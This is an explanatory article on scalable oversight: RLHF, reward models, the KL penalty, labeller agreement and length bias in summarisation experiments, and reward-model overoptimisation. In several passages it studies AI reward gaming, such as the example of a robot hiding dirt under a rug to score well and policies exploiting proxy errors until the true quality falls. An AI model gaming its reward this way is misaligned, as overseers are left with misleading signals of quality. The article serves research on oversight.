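# Scalable human oversight of model outputs that are hard to evaluate

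## Why some outputs are hard to evaluate, and how models learn from human judgement

Scalable oversight is the problem of giving a machine-learning model a reliable training signal on tasks that people cannot evaluate well or often enough. It arises mostly with large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Such a model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Its developers then train it further on feedback about the quality of what it writes.

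How hard an output is to judge depends on the task. Anyone can check in a few seconds that 348 + 276 makes 624, and two people who check it will agree. Judging a summary of a post on Reddit, a discussion website, takes a few minutes and is more subjective. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a post by a young man who is nervous about the first date of his life, a trip to the beach. He previously had a girlfriend for three years, but they never went on dates. The human-written summary opens with "First date after 3 years in a relationship", which is more or less true but omits that this is his first date ever. Readers will disagree about whether that omission matters.

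A summary of a novel is even harder to evaluate. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues hired people to work on book summaries for *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), and these workers needed over 12 hours on average to read a whole book. Someone who hasn't read the book can tell whether a summary is fluent, but not whether it gets the plot right.

### Where the term comes from

The term "scalable oversight" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), which sets out five research problems about accidents in machine learning. In some of them, the designer has specified the wrong objective. In scalable oversight, the designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way to evaluate it, but evaluating it often is impractical.

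The running example is a robot that cleans an office. Its designers roughly want to satisfy a user who has spent a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so the robot has to learn from quicker signals, such as whether the user looks happy on walking in or whether any dirt is visible. These signals are imperfect substitutes for careful inspection, since a robot that hides the mess under the rug scores well on visible dirt.

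Amodei and colleagues propose using a "limited oversight budget" to evaluate the true objective a few times, and filling the gaps with frequent evaluations by an imperfect proxy. Researchers often call the trusted evaluation, which takes more resources, "gold". Training is meant to satisfy the gold judgement, but researchers use it sparingly, to check the proxy that supplies most of the evaluations.

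The 2016 paper also states the idea more precisely, as *semi-supervised* reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to earn higher rewards. In the semi-supervised version, the system sees the reward for only a small fraction of its attempts, although its designers still assess it on all of them. The simplest experiment that Amodei and colleagues suggest is to show the system its reward on a random 10% of attempts and test whether it can learn nearly as fast as if it had seen every reward. A system that ignores the other attempts will learn very slowly. To learn faster, it has to find easily obtained signals that predict the reward, and learn when those signals stop predicting it. In the variant they find most interesting, the system can request the reward for the attempts from which it would learn most.

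In 2016 the difficulty was cost, but the meaning of scalable oversight has since widened. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires, including systems that know things their overseers do not. Two surveys from the following year define it differently. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) keeps the older definition, effective supervision with limited resources and bandwidth, while *AI Alignment* (2023) includes both the cost of frequent human evaluation and the complexity of what people have to evaluate. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, applies the term to one proposed remedy, a process in which weaker AI systems supervise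 stronger ones, and this usage makes it easy to lose sight of the problem itself.

### Too few judgements, or no competent judge

The term "scalable oversight" now covers two different difficulties. In some tasks a competent judge can check only a few outputs, while in others no available judge can tell a good output from a bad one without help.

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that discussions of scalable oversight focus too much on actions that humans could never understand. He thought the more central case was a model whose individual actions a person could understand after long enough study, but which takes too many actions for people to study each one that long. The main constraint is then how much human labour a project can put into checking each action, and the aim of research is to get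 better oversight from the same amount of labour.

Shlegeris grants that there is no practical difference between "we cannot afford to check it" and "we could never check it" when an action is so subtle that checking it would cost more than the whole AI project. He doubts that this extreme will matter most in practice, because he thinks much of the risk comes from early powerful models that are not much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that a dangerous action by such a model would go undetected if the project spent its entire budget on checking it, but very plausible that it would pass the checks an ordinary action gets.

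A commenter on the post gave the example of an AI system that has to fix a bug in a large program. The system writes code, runs tests and submits the result. A human reviewer must then rate the work and decide whether it does harm, for instance by opening a security hole. The reviewer only needs to know how good the submitted fix is, not what the best possible fix would be, but even that may mean reading parts of the program, the new tests and the record of what the system did.

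Ye and Benton (2026) make the same distinction in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They observe that much existing research assumes outputs are too difficult for any human to supervise. They instead study the situation in which people could still supervise, but the model produces outputs faster than people can read them. This can happen because few people have the expertise, or because fully evaluating each output takes too long.

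The two cases need different remedies. When good judgements are scarce, researchers can try to get more out of each one by choosing carefully which outputs to have judged, asking for reasons as well as verdicts, or training a more readily available judge to imitate the original. The original judge can still check the imitator for mistakes. When no judge is competent, collecting more verdicts adds more of the same errors. The judge needs help, perhaps from another model that points out flaws, and researchers need some other way to find out whether the help worked. One way is sandwiching, in which non-experts oversee a model with assistance and experts check the result only at the end.

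Many real tasks fall between the two. Judging a summary of a novel is expensive but possible for a labeller who has read the book, and practically impossible for one who has not and will not be paid for the twelve hours of reading. Wu and colleagues mention a harder case, a summary of an entire sub-field of science, where the judge would need a great deal of both time and knowledge. Progress in AI also shifts tasks from one difficulty to the other. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk given when he worked on alignment at OpenAI, Jan Leike (2023) pointed out that models take on harder tasks as they improve, while the difficulty of what people can reliably evaluate stays the same.

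### The standard recipe

The usual way to train a language model on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Stiennon and colleagues describe its four steps for Reddit summaries, and Wu and colleagues follow them closely for books. The model that learns to produce the outputs is called the policy.

In imitation learning, people write demonstrations for the model to copy. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each successive token (a word or part of a word) in the human text. This teaches the model to produce recognisable summaries, but Stiennon and colleagues list reasons why it falls short of producing good ones. Imitation doesn't distinguish serious errors, such as an invented fact, from trivial ones, such as a different choice of synonym. The model also learns to copy careless demonstrations along with careful ones. Imitation also requires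 people who can write the desired output themselves.

**Comparisons.** A labeller reads a post and two summaries of it and picks the better one. Each choice is a comparison and counts as one label. The summaries come from the current policy, earlier models and the human reference, which is the summary the post's author wrote. Comparisons are quicker to make than demonstrations. For passages from novels, Wu and colleagues estimate that reading the passage takes 2.5 minutes, after which writing a summary takes 4 minutes and comparing two takes 1.5 minutes. They also note that a comparison conveys less than one bit of information, while a written summary conveys potentially thousands. However, a comparison shows which of two outputs a person prefers, which a demonstration does not show directly.

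This step assumes that judging is easier than producing. Leike defends this as a very general principle: a buyer can choose between two telephones without being able to build either, and a programmer can confirm a bug that someone else has pointed out more easily than find it. He allows for exceptions, such as in cryptography. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that can be measured in models. A model has a "generation-verification gap" if the output it picks as the best of several of its own is better, on average, than one drawn at random. Judging can still be hard even when it is easier than producing, as with the novel, where judging the summary still takes the twelve hours.

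**The reward model.** Reinforcement learning consumes far more judgements than people can give. Stiennon and colleagues ran it for a million summaries per policy. They therefore train a second model, the reward model, to stand in for the labellers. It starts as a copy of the model from the imitation step, with an added layer that turns a post and a summary into a single number, the score r. Training adjusts the reward model to make this quantity small, averaged over all the comparisons:

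loss = −log σ( r(preferred) − r(other) )

Here log is the natural logarithm and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number z into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−z). Applied to the difference between two scores, it predicts how likely a labeller is to prefer one summary to the other. Suppose the reward model gives the preferred summary 1.5 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1, σ(1) is about 0.73, and the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the scores were reversed, the predicted probability of the labeller's actual choice would be 0.27 and the loss 1.31. The mistaken pair also has a larger effect on training, because the size of the loss gradient with respect to the difference is one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.73 for the mistaken pair and 0.27 for the correct one. Since only differences enter the formula, the scores have no natural zero, so Stiennon and colleagues shift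 them afterwards to make the reference summaries average 0.

**Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.** The policy now writes summaries, the reward model scores each one when it is complete, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. Left to itself this would carry the policy far from anything the labellers had seen. So the reward includes a deduction:

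R = r − β · log( p_policy / p_start )

Here p_policy is the probability the current policy assigns to the summary, p_start is the probability the model from the imitation step assigns to it, and β sets the strength of the deduction. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own outputs is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The deduction is therefore called a "KL penalty".

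Stiennon and colleagues used β = 0.05 in their main runs. Suppose a 40-token summary scores 2.0, and the policy now gives each token about 1.65 times the probability that the starting model does. The logarithm of 1.65 is about 0.5, which adds up to 20 over 40 tokens. The penalty is 0.05 × 20 = 1.0, so the reward falls from 2.0 to 1.0. A plainer summary of the same length scores 1.5, but its tokens are only about 1.1 times as likely as under the starting model. Its log ratio is about 4, so the penalty is 0.2 and the reward is 1.3. The policy therefore learns to favour the plainer summary, although the reward model scored it lower.

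According to Stiennon and colleagues, the term discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and keeps it near outputs like those the reward model was trained on. Further away, the scores become unreliable, and past some point more training raises the score while the summaries get worse, which researchers call overoptimisation. Wu and colleagues saw a mild form of the collapse when, at one stage, their policy began noticeably many summaries with "[X] reflects". They usually started each round of reinforcement learning from the latest imitation-trained model and measured the penalty relative to that model. Choosing β is still a matter of judgement. They mostly used 0.02, which they picked ad hoc to keep the divergence in a range that looked reasonable.

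Developers can then repeat the cycle, with labellers comparing samples from the improved policy and the reward model learning from the enlarged collection.

In the terms used in 2016, the comparisons are the limited calls to a trusted judge, and the reward model is the proxy that can be queried as often as needed. But the labellers are already a stand-in for the researchers. Stiennon and colleagues define the task as writing summaries that are as good as possible by the researchers' own judgement, and say they hired labellers because they could not do enough comparisons themselves. Errors can therefore enter in two places, between the researchers and the labellers and between the labellers and the reward model. The method eases the shortage of human judgement considerably, but it does not help when a labeller cannot tell which output is better, because the reward model learns the labeller's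 mistakes too. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) states that the preferences of non-expert raters cannot certify that a piece of writing is of expert quality.

### Tasks that a program can check

For some tasks, developers do not need the reward model. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can compare the model's final answer with it. For code, a program can run unit tests, which run the code on fixed inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Leike gave the example of chess, where developers can train a player without understanding its strategy because they only need to know who won. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and much of models' recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from it.

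A check of this kind takes almost no resources, so it can be run on every one of a million attempts, and its verdict does not depend on how tired a judge is or how confident an answer sounds. Ye and Benton note that where a verifier exists, increasing the amount of supervision is relatively straightforward. Even then, tests cover only the cases that someone thought to include. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also points out that a developer may care about style, consistency or length, which checking the final answer does not measure.

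All of this depends on having a right answer to check against, a condition that *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes as fundamental to the method. Summarising has no single right answer. The post about the beach has many good summaries, and a program that compared each with a stored one would reject nearly all of them. For years summarisation researchers relied on ROUGE, which measures how many words a summary shares with a human-written one. But "Anna left Tom" and "Tom left Anna" share every word and mean different things. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers a list of six qualities, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style, and warned that none is a simple yes-or-no matter and that there are no firm rules for trading one off against another.

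This problem is worse for essays and stories, because part of what makes them good is their originality. One could in principle test a research plan by carrying it out, but that might take months, and a good plan can still lead to a disappointing result. Motwani and colleagues cite an estimate that 56.4% of real use of language models involves open-ended writing of some kind, including advice and explanation. They say the performance gap between such tasks and checkable ones has widened as training on automatic checks has grown.

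A recent compromise is the rubric, a list of explicit criteria for a good answer. A language model judges the output on each criterion, and its verdicts are combined into one reward. This allows something like automatic checking of medical advice or fiction, but the reward depends on the model that does the judging. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the reward is still a proxy, and that a more capable judge does not fix this if the rubric omits an important kind of failure.

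## Short summaries of Reddit posts, trained on human comparisons

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a model trained on people's comparisons would write better summaries of Reddit posts than one that only imitated human writing. Most Reddit posts take about a minute to read, so the judges were able to check a summary against the source, and only their time was limited.

### The posts and the models

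Reddit users often end a long post with a "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), a summary of a sentence or two. An existing dataset pairs about 3 million posts with these summaries. Stiennon and colleagues removed duplicates, kept only subreddits (Reddit's topic forums) that a general reader can follow, and dropped posts longer than 512 tokens. They then kept only posts whose TL;DR had 24 to 48 tokens, very roughly 20 to 35 words. This left 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them on relationships.

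The researchers kept the range of lengths narrow to have enough human summaries of similar length to compare with the trained models' summaries, which tended to be close to the upper limit. The filter also raised the quality of the human summaries somewhat, because TL;DRs of fewer than 16 tokens were usually poor. Reinforcement learning needs posts but no reference summaries, so for that step the researchers used a larger set of about 288,000 posts.

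The models had the same design as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of that year. The researchers used feedback to train policies with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For comparison, they also trained models of up to 13 billion parameters only to imitate the TL;DRs. They released 64,832 human comparisons, which had taken labellers thousands of hours. The reinforcement learning for the larger policy took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running one specialised processor for 320 days.

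### Training and monitoring the labellers

In an earlier project by some of the same researchers, labellers liked summaries that copied sentences from the source, and the finished model wrote summaries that the labellers rated highly but the researchers thought were fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore began by doing many comparisons themselves, and wrote the instructions only after discussing their disagreements with a few early labellers.

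The researchers hired labellers through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labelling companies. New labellers went through paid training in which they compared summaries from a shared set. For some comparisons, they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Only those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough stayed on. Labellers were paid by the hour, regardless of how many comparisons they made.

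Before seeing the post, a labeller wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which exposed ambiguities that readers who know the story tend to miss. The labeller then read the post and compared the summaries on a 9-point scale, from the first being definitely better to the second being definitely better. Between 10 and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could see who disagreed with whom. The researchers also answered labellers' questions in a chat room, held office hours and dismissed the weakest performers. To detect gradual changes in the labellers' standards, they repeated comparisons between an imitation-trained model's summaries and the reference summaries in most batches. The results stayed roughly constant.

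### Results

Labellers preferred the 1.3B feedback-trained policy's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times its size. The 6.7B feedback-trained policy's summaries were preferred roughly 70% of the time, or about 65% after Stiennon and colleagues controlled for length.

A win rate does not show what is better about the preferred summary. Labellers therefore also gave separate Likert ratings from 1 to 7 for four qualities:

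- coverage, or how much of the important information the summary includes;
- accuracy, or whether the post supports what the summary states;
- coherence, or how easy the summary is to read on its own;
- overall quality.

The instructions limited the accuracy score to 5 if a summary made any statement, however small, that the post did not contain. The 6.7B feedback-trained policy received a perfect overall score for 45% of its summaries, compared with 23% for the references and 20% for the imitation-trained model of the same size. The feedback-trained policies led on all four qualities, most clearly on coverage. Every model scored high on coherence.

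Individual ratings are less consistent. In one post, a young man cannot tell whether the girl he has been taking out sees him as a boyfriend. His own TL;DR claims that feelings were "obviously mutual", although in the post she turns her cheek when he tries to kiss her. The labeller gave his TL;DR 4 for accuracy, 7 for coverage and 6 overall, and gave the summaries from both feedback-trained policies 7 in every category. For a post by an employee who forgot to hand in her schedule, the human summary got 6 overall and the 6.7B policy's summary got 5.

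The comparison with imitation (61% against 43%) is also less fair than it looks. The feedback-trained policies drew on thousands of hours of work by trained labellers, while the imitation-trained models learned only from what Reddit users happened to write. In a fair test, the same labellers would have spent the same hours writing demonstrations. Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge this and say that such a baseline was too expensive. Their result shows that comparisons add a great deal to imitation of Reddit users, but not whether equally expensive demonstrations would have done as well.

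These results come from 2020 models, which are tiny by current standards, but other researchers have reproduced the pattern. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the whole procedure with Pythia, a family of openly available models. Larger models again did better, and the best, with 6.9 billion parameters, beat the reference summaries nearly 80% of the time. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, judged the summaries, so this figure is not comparable with the 2020 ones. In the original experiment, optimising too far against an early reward model produced near-gibberish.

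### How often the judges agreed

All these results depend on the labellers' judgement, so Stiennon and colleagues measured how often two people chose the same summary. Someone choosing at random would agree with anyone else half the time.

| Judges | Summaries they compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller and researcher | Pairs from the 1.3B imitation-trained model | 77% ± 2 |
| Two researchers | Pairs from the 1.3B imitation-trained model | 73% ± 4 |
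| Labeller and researcher | Final evaluation against the references | 73% ± 3 |
| Two labellers | Final evaluation against the references | 73% ± 2 |
| Two labellers | Pairs from the 6.7B feedback-trained policy | 60% ± 6 |

The 77% and 73% in the first two rows are often quoted together. They suggest that a labeller could substitute for a researcher about as well as another researcher could. The four-point difference is within the margin of error, so it isn't evidence that labellers understood the task better than researchers did.

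Many pairs of summaries have no clear right answer, which helps explain why agreement was only 73% on such a simple task. If every pair did have a right answer, two judges who each found it independently 84% of the time would agree in 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%, of cases. In one post, a bride-to-be whose mother left when she was 14 is afraid of breaking down while trying on dresses with her future mother-in-law. One summary says that she has doubts about trying on dresses, which she never quite says. The other is entirely accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and causing offence, not the wider situation. Four labellers chose the inaccurate summary and three the accurate one. When researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%.

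Random disagreement of this kind cannot produce a false win. Suppose a policy's summary is better in 70% of pairs and labellers pick the better one 84% of the time. The measured win rate is 0.70 × 0.84 + 0.30 × 0.16, or about 64%, so the errors make the policy look worse than it is. An error that all the labellers share is more dangerous, because it pushes the win rate in one direction and leaves agreement high. The obvious candidate was a preference for longer summaries.

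### Longer or better?

In the post about the first date, the human summary has 21 words and the one from the 6.7B policy has 28. The policy's summary says that this is his "first ever date", which the human's omits. It also includes the bicycle ride and "I'm a bit nervous and excited. Thanks!" A labeller who prefers it may be responding to the corrected omission or to the additional detail.

To separate the two, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, to all their comparisons. It predicts the labeller's choice from which systems wrote the two summaries and from the ratio of their lengths:

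log-odds that A wins = (q_A − q_B) + c · ln( length_A / length_B )

Here q is a quality score for each system, c measures how strongly length influences labellers, and the log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing. Suppose a policy and the human writers are equally good, so q_A − q_B is zero, but the policy always writes 28 words to their 21 and c is 2. The length term is 2 × ln(28/21), or about 0.58, which corresponds to a win rate of 64%. That is higher than the real 1.3B policy's 61%, though it would come entirely from length. Setting the length term to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, which is 50% in this example.

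In the real data the correction was much smaller. A fall from roughly 70% to 65% lowers the log-odds from about 0.85 to 0.62, so length accounted for around a quarter of the larger policy's advantage over the references. It also accounted for about a third of the gap between feedback and imitation at that size. Stiennon and colleagues also plotted quality against length, which does not rely on the formula. The 6.7B policy scored higher than both the references and the imitation-trained model at every length.

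Labellers had some preference for length, and the reward model exaggerated it. The researchers asked people to improve existing summaries with small edits, then had other labellers choose between the old and new versions. Labellers chose the improved version 89% of the time when the edit had made it longer, but only 76% when it had made it shorter. The 6.7B reward model also scored the improved version higher 89% of the time when it was longer, but only 63% or 66% of the time when it was shorter (the paper gives both figures). Because they were trained on such scores, the policies drifted towards the length limit.

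Later analyses suggest that the length bias in the labels themselves is mild. Huang and colleagues found that the median preferred summary in the dataset has 32 tokens and the median rejected one has 30. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) also describes the length bias in this dataset as small. On news articles, *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (2022) found only a weak correlation between the difference in length and the difference in votes, 0.17 for CNN stories and 0.02 for BBC ones.

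For their book summaries, Wu and colleagues tried to keep length from influencing the comparisons by telling labellers to treat each summary's length as its budget and judge which summary had used its budget better. With that instruction, length had no significant effect.

No correction can fully separate length from quality, because a summary may be better for being longer. Labellers were asked to judge coverage, among other things, and longer summaries can cover more, so controlling for length may remove some real differences in quality. *JudgmentBench* (2026) met the same difficulty with newer outputs. It took pairs in which the better output was nearly always the longer one, had the outputs rewritten to reverse the difference in length, and asked the same people to judge again. It concluded that even this did not isolate length bias, since rewriting a text to a word count can also change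 its quality.

### Better than whose writing?

Stiennon and colleagues state that their policies' summaries are better than the human demonstrations in the dataset. This is easily retold as the much larger claim that the summaries are "better than human-written". The demonstrations came from Reddit users summing up their own posts for free. These users had not seen the labellers' instructions, and they were writing for readers who had the whole post directly above the summary.

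An example from Huang and colleagues shows the effect. A 22-year-old man who lives with his girlfriend of five years has developed feelings for a friend and has told his girlfriend. His TL;DR is a string of fragments, including "fell in love with an other person; admitted it". A summary by one of their feedback-trained policies uses fuller sentences and includes a request for advice, but it leaves out the confession, a central event in the post. Their largest reward model scored the human summary at −1.7 and the policy's at 2.9. By the sigmoid formula, the model therefore predicts that labellers would choose the policy's version about 99% of the time.

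The test favoured the policy in another way. The judges came from the pool of labellers whose comparisons had trained the reward model, so the policy had in effect been trained to suit their preferences, while the Reddit users had no such training. This is not a flaw if the aim is to satisfy these judges, whose criteria came from the researchers. But the experiment did not include a skilled writer given the same instructions and feedback, who might well have beaten the policy.

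A test on news articles showed how misleading a poor reference summary can be. Stiennon and colleagues had the policies they had trained on Reddit summarise articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* with no further training. Labellers rated the overall quality of the summaries from 1 to 7.

| Source of the summary | Average length (characters) | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model, imitation of Reddit TL;DRs | 127 | 4.41 |
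| 6.7B policy, feedback on Reddit summaries | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B model, imitation of news references | 300 | 5.40 |
| Human reference | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, a Google model trained on news references | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The policy trained with feedback on Reddit posts came close to the human reference with a little over half the characters, and the skill clearly carried over better from feedback than from imitation. But coming close to the human reference means less than it seems to, because copying the first three sentences of the article scored higher than the reference, as the last row shows. Part of the difference was due to length, but after adjusting for it, the researchers still estimated 5.68 for the copied sentences and 5.54 for the reference.

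The researchers suspected that the labellers had made an error, and went through 143 of these comparisons. In 20 of them the labeller had rated the copied sentences at least three points higher. Thirteen of those 20 references left out a key point of the article, and ten contained information that the article did not. This happened because the references were originally highlights on the news sites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. One article was about a technology company that hired pole-dancing robots to attract visitors to a London event. Its reference included the artist's name and the fact that the robots were made of old car parts, but left out the company and the event. The reference scored 3, and the article's first three sentences scored 7. The researchers concluded that the labellers had judged reasonably and that treating the highlights as reference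 summaries might be a problem.

The researchers chose Reddit for training partly because the opening sentences of a post make a bad summary (one begins "I'm 20 f, my boss is around 50 years old"), so the policy could not have beaten the TL;DRs by copying them. The experiment supports the claim that labellers trained to the researchers' criteria preferred the 6.7B policy's summaries to the posters' own about two times in three, at equal length. Any such claim about a newer model's summaries also depends on who wrote the human ones.

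### Later studies of the disagreements

Because the comparisons are public, other researchers have studied what the labellers disagreed about. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes two pairs of summaries that 22 labellers judged. In the first pair, both summaries are about whether to revisit childhood places or see new ones on a road trip across the United States, and the labellers split 11 to 11. In the second, one summary explains that the post's author is dating a married man who is separated but still lives with his wife, and that none of her friends support her. The other garbles the part about the friends, and all 22 labellers rejected it. Agreement therefore depends heavily on how different the two summaries are, as well as on how careful the labellers are.

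Ratings on the 9-point scale show a similar pattern. *DecipherPref* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2023) sampled 5,000 of the comparisons and found that labellers had called one summary "definitely" better in 30% of them and "possibly" better in 26%. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, picked the labeller's choice in 81% of the definite cases and 61% of the possible ones. Both ends of the scale, 1 and 9, mark a definite preference. Huang and colleagues read 1 as very low confidence, so they thought it odd that their reward models were most accurate there. Their results make sense when both ends are read as definite preferences, because the largest model's accuracy is 80% at one end and 77% at the other, and falls to between 58 and 59% on either side of the middle.

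Hu and colleagues also tried to work out what had swayed the labellers. They used GPT-4 to tag each summary with features such as fluency, invented facts and fidelity to the purpose of the post, then estimated how strongly each feature was associated with winning. Serving the same purpose as the post, such as asking for advice, came first. Clarity came second and matching the post's style third, although the labellers' instructions had ranked style last. Having no invented facts came only seventh, although having several was the feature most strongly associated with losing. The ranking is approximate, because good features tend to occur together and GPT-4 made errors in 7 of the 50 summaries that the researchers checked by hand. Still, it suggests that labellers penalised serious inaccuracy more than a single error, which fits the 6 out of 7 for the TL;DR with the "obviously mutual" feelings.

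Gooding and Mansoor tested whether reward models learn best from unanimous comparisons alone, since near-ties can produce labels close to coin tosses. They trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons each: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest, a spread across the range, and a random sample. The spread gave the most accurate model on held-out comparisons, ahead of the high-agreement set, and the low-agreement set gave clearly the worst. On news summaries rated by experts, the high-agreement model's scores

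 followed the ratings for factual consistency best, while the model trained on the spread was better at recognising whether a summary had selected the important content.

Their explanation is that unanimous pairs mostly teach a model to spot obvious faults, and that it learns finer judgements only from harder pairs. The spread's advantage over the random sample is weak evidence, because the two sets had a similar make-up. Stiennon and colleagues had found something comparable in 2020, when their reward model did better with the labels that labellers were less sure of than without them.

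## What optimisation does when the judge is flawed

Reinforcement learning searches for outputs that score highly, including those that score highly by mistake. If only the reward model is wrong, people can see that the outputs have got worse. If the labellers themselves are wrong, the outputs may look better to them.

### Pushing one reward model too far

Stiennon and colleagues tested the effects of optimising a policy too heavily against its reward model. They trained a range of policies against an early version of their reward model for Reddit summaries, varying the strength of the KL penalty. One policy reached a KL divergence of 250 from the imitation-trained model. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with the reference summaries.

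A little optimisation improved the summaries, as the reward model predicted. With more optimisation, the labellers' preference for the summaries fell further and further below the prediction. Eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the labellers' choices.

The researchers tested ROUGE, a measure based on shared words, with best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n summaries and a scoring method picks the best one. Picking by ROUGE reached its highest win rate at a smaller n than picking by a reward model, and that win rate was much lower. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of pairs from the imitation-trained model, but on only about 50%, the level of chance, of pairs from the feedback-trained policy, whose summaries were better.

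### Replacing people with a synthetic judge

Measuring this effect precisely takes many human judgements, because researchers need a reliable win rate at every stage of training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project on following written instructions. They treated the scores of this model, the gold judge, as the truth.

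The gold judge labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. Gao and colleagues used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to imitate the gold judge. They then optimised a policy against one of these imitators, the proxy, and used the gold judge to check whether the responses had improved.

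They measured how far a policy had moved by the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy, which they called d. They took the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence follows directly from the number of responses:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 148 responses gives a divergence of about 4, so d is 2. For reinforcement learning, the researchers had to measure the divergence during training.

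### Where the peak lies

Two simple curves described the average gold score R, relative to the starting policy:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α determines how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β determines how much the proxy's errors lower it later. Both can depend on the proxy's size and the number of comparisons it learned from. The curve for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the starting point, because its slope there is infinite.

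Suppose α is 0.8 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n sampling (invented values). The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which is zero when d = α/(2β) = 0.8/0.4 = 2. At that point the gold score is 2 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.8.

| Responses to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| about 148 | 2 | 0.8 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.6 |

In this example, choosing from 22,000 responses gives no better result than choosing from six, although the proxy scores the winner much higher.

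Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses. They then ran the experiment with up to 60,000, and the curve predicted the results well, which makes it more credible than a curve fitted to all the data afterwards.

Reinforcement learning moves a policy much further than best-of-n sampling does for the same improvement, so the same distance d does not represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods. When the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

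The curves are averages over many prompts. For a single prompt, the gold judge's score can vary erratically as the proxy chooses from more responses. Given 10 responses to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy picked "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the proxy and 0.48 with the gold judge. Given 100, it picked a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 with the proxy and −0.34 with the gold judge. Given 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold judge scored 0.55, higher than the sponge.

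### Why the gold score falls

Random errors in the proxy would slow improvement but not reverse it. Suppose the proxy's score is the gold score plus an independent error, with both normally distributed and equal in variance. On average, half of any gain in the proxy's score would then be a gain in the gold score, and the other half would be error.

The decline needs another explanation, and Gao and colleagues think it comes mostly from responses unlike those the proxy learned from. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy may score any longer answer higher. A policy that exploits this will eventually write answers so long that the extra length no longer helps. In other experiments, the researchers had seen policies write very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

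The same rise and fall appears in newer methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold judgement and found that the reinforcement-learning curve fitted these methods too. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the evidence for a peak is stronger than for that exact formula. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

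### How many comparisons a reward model needs

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, Gao and colleagues' reward models learned almost nothing. A model that guesses has an average loss of ln 2, or 0.693, and one pass through 2,000 comparisons lowered this only to 0.686. Four passes through the same comparisons lowered it to 0.684 and did not change the gold score of the optimised outputs. One pass through 8,000 different comparisons involved the same amount of training but lowered the loss to 0.655, so the reward models needed more distinct judgements.

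Beyond that threshold, every model improved with more comparisons, and larger ones generally improved faster. More data raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation. Larger models did not pass the threshold noticeably earlier, although Gao and colleagues mention that some of their other internal results contradicted this.

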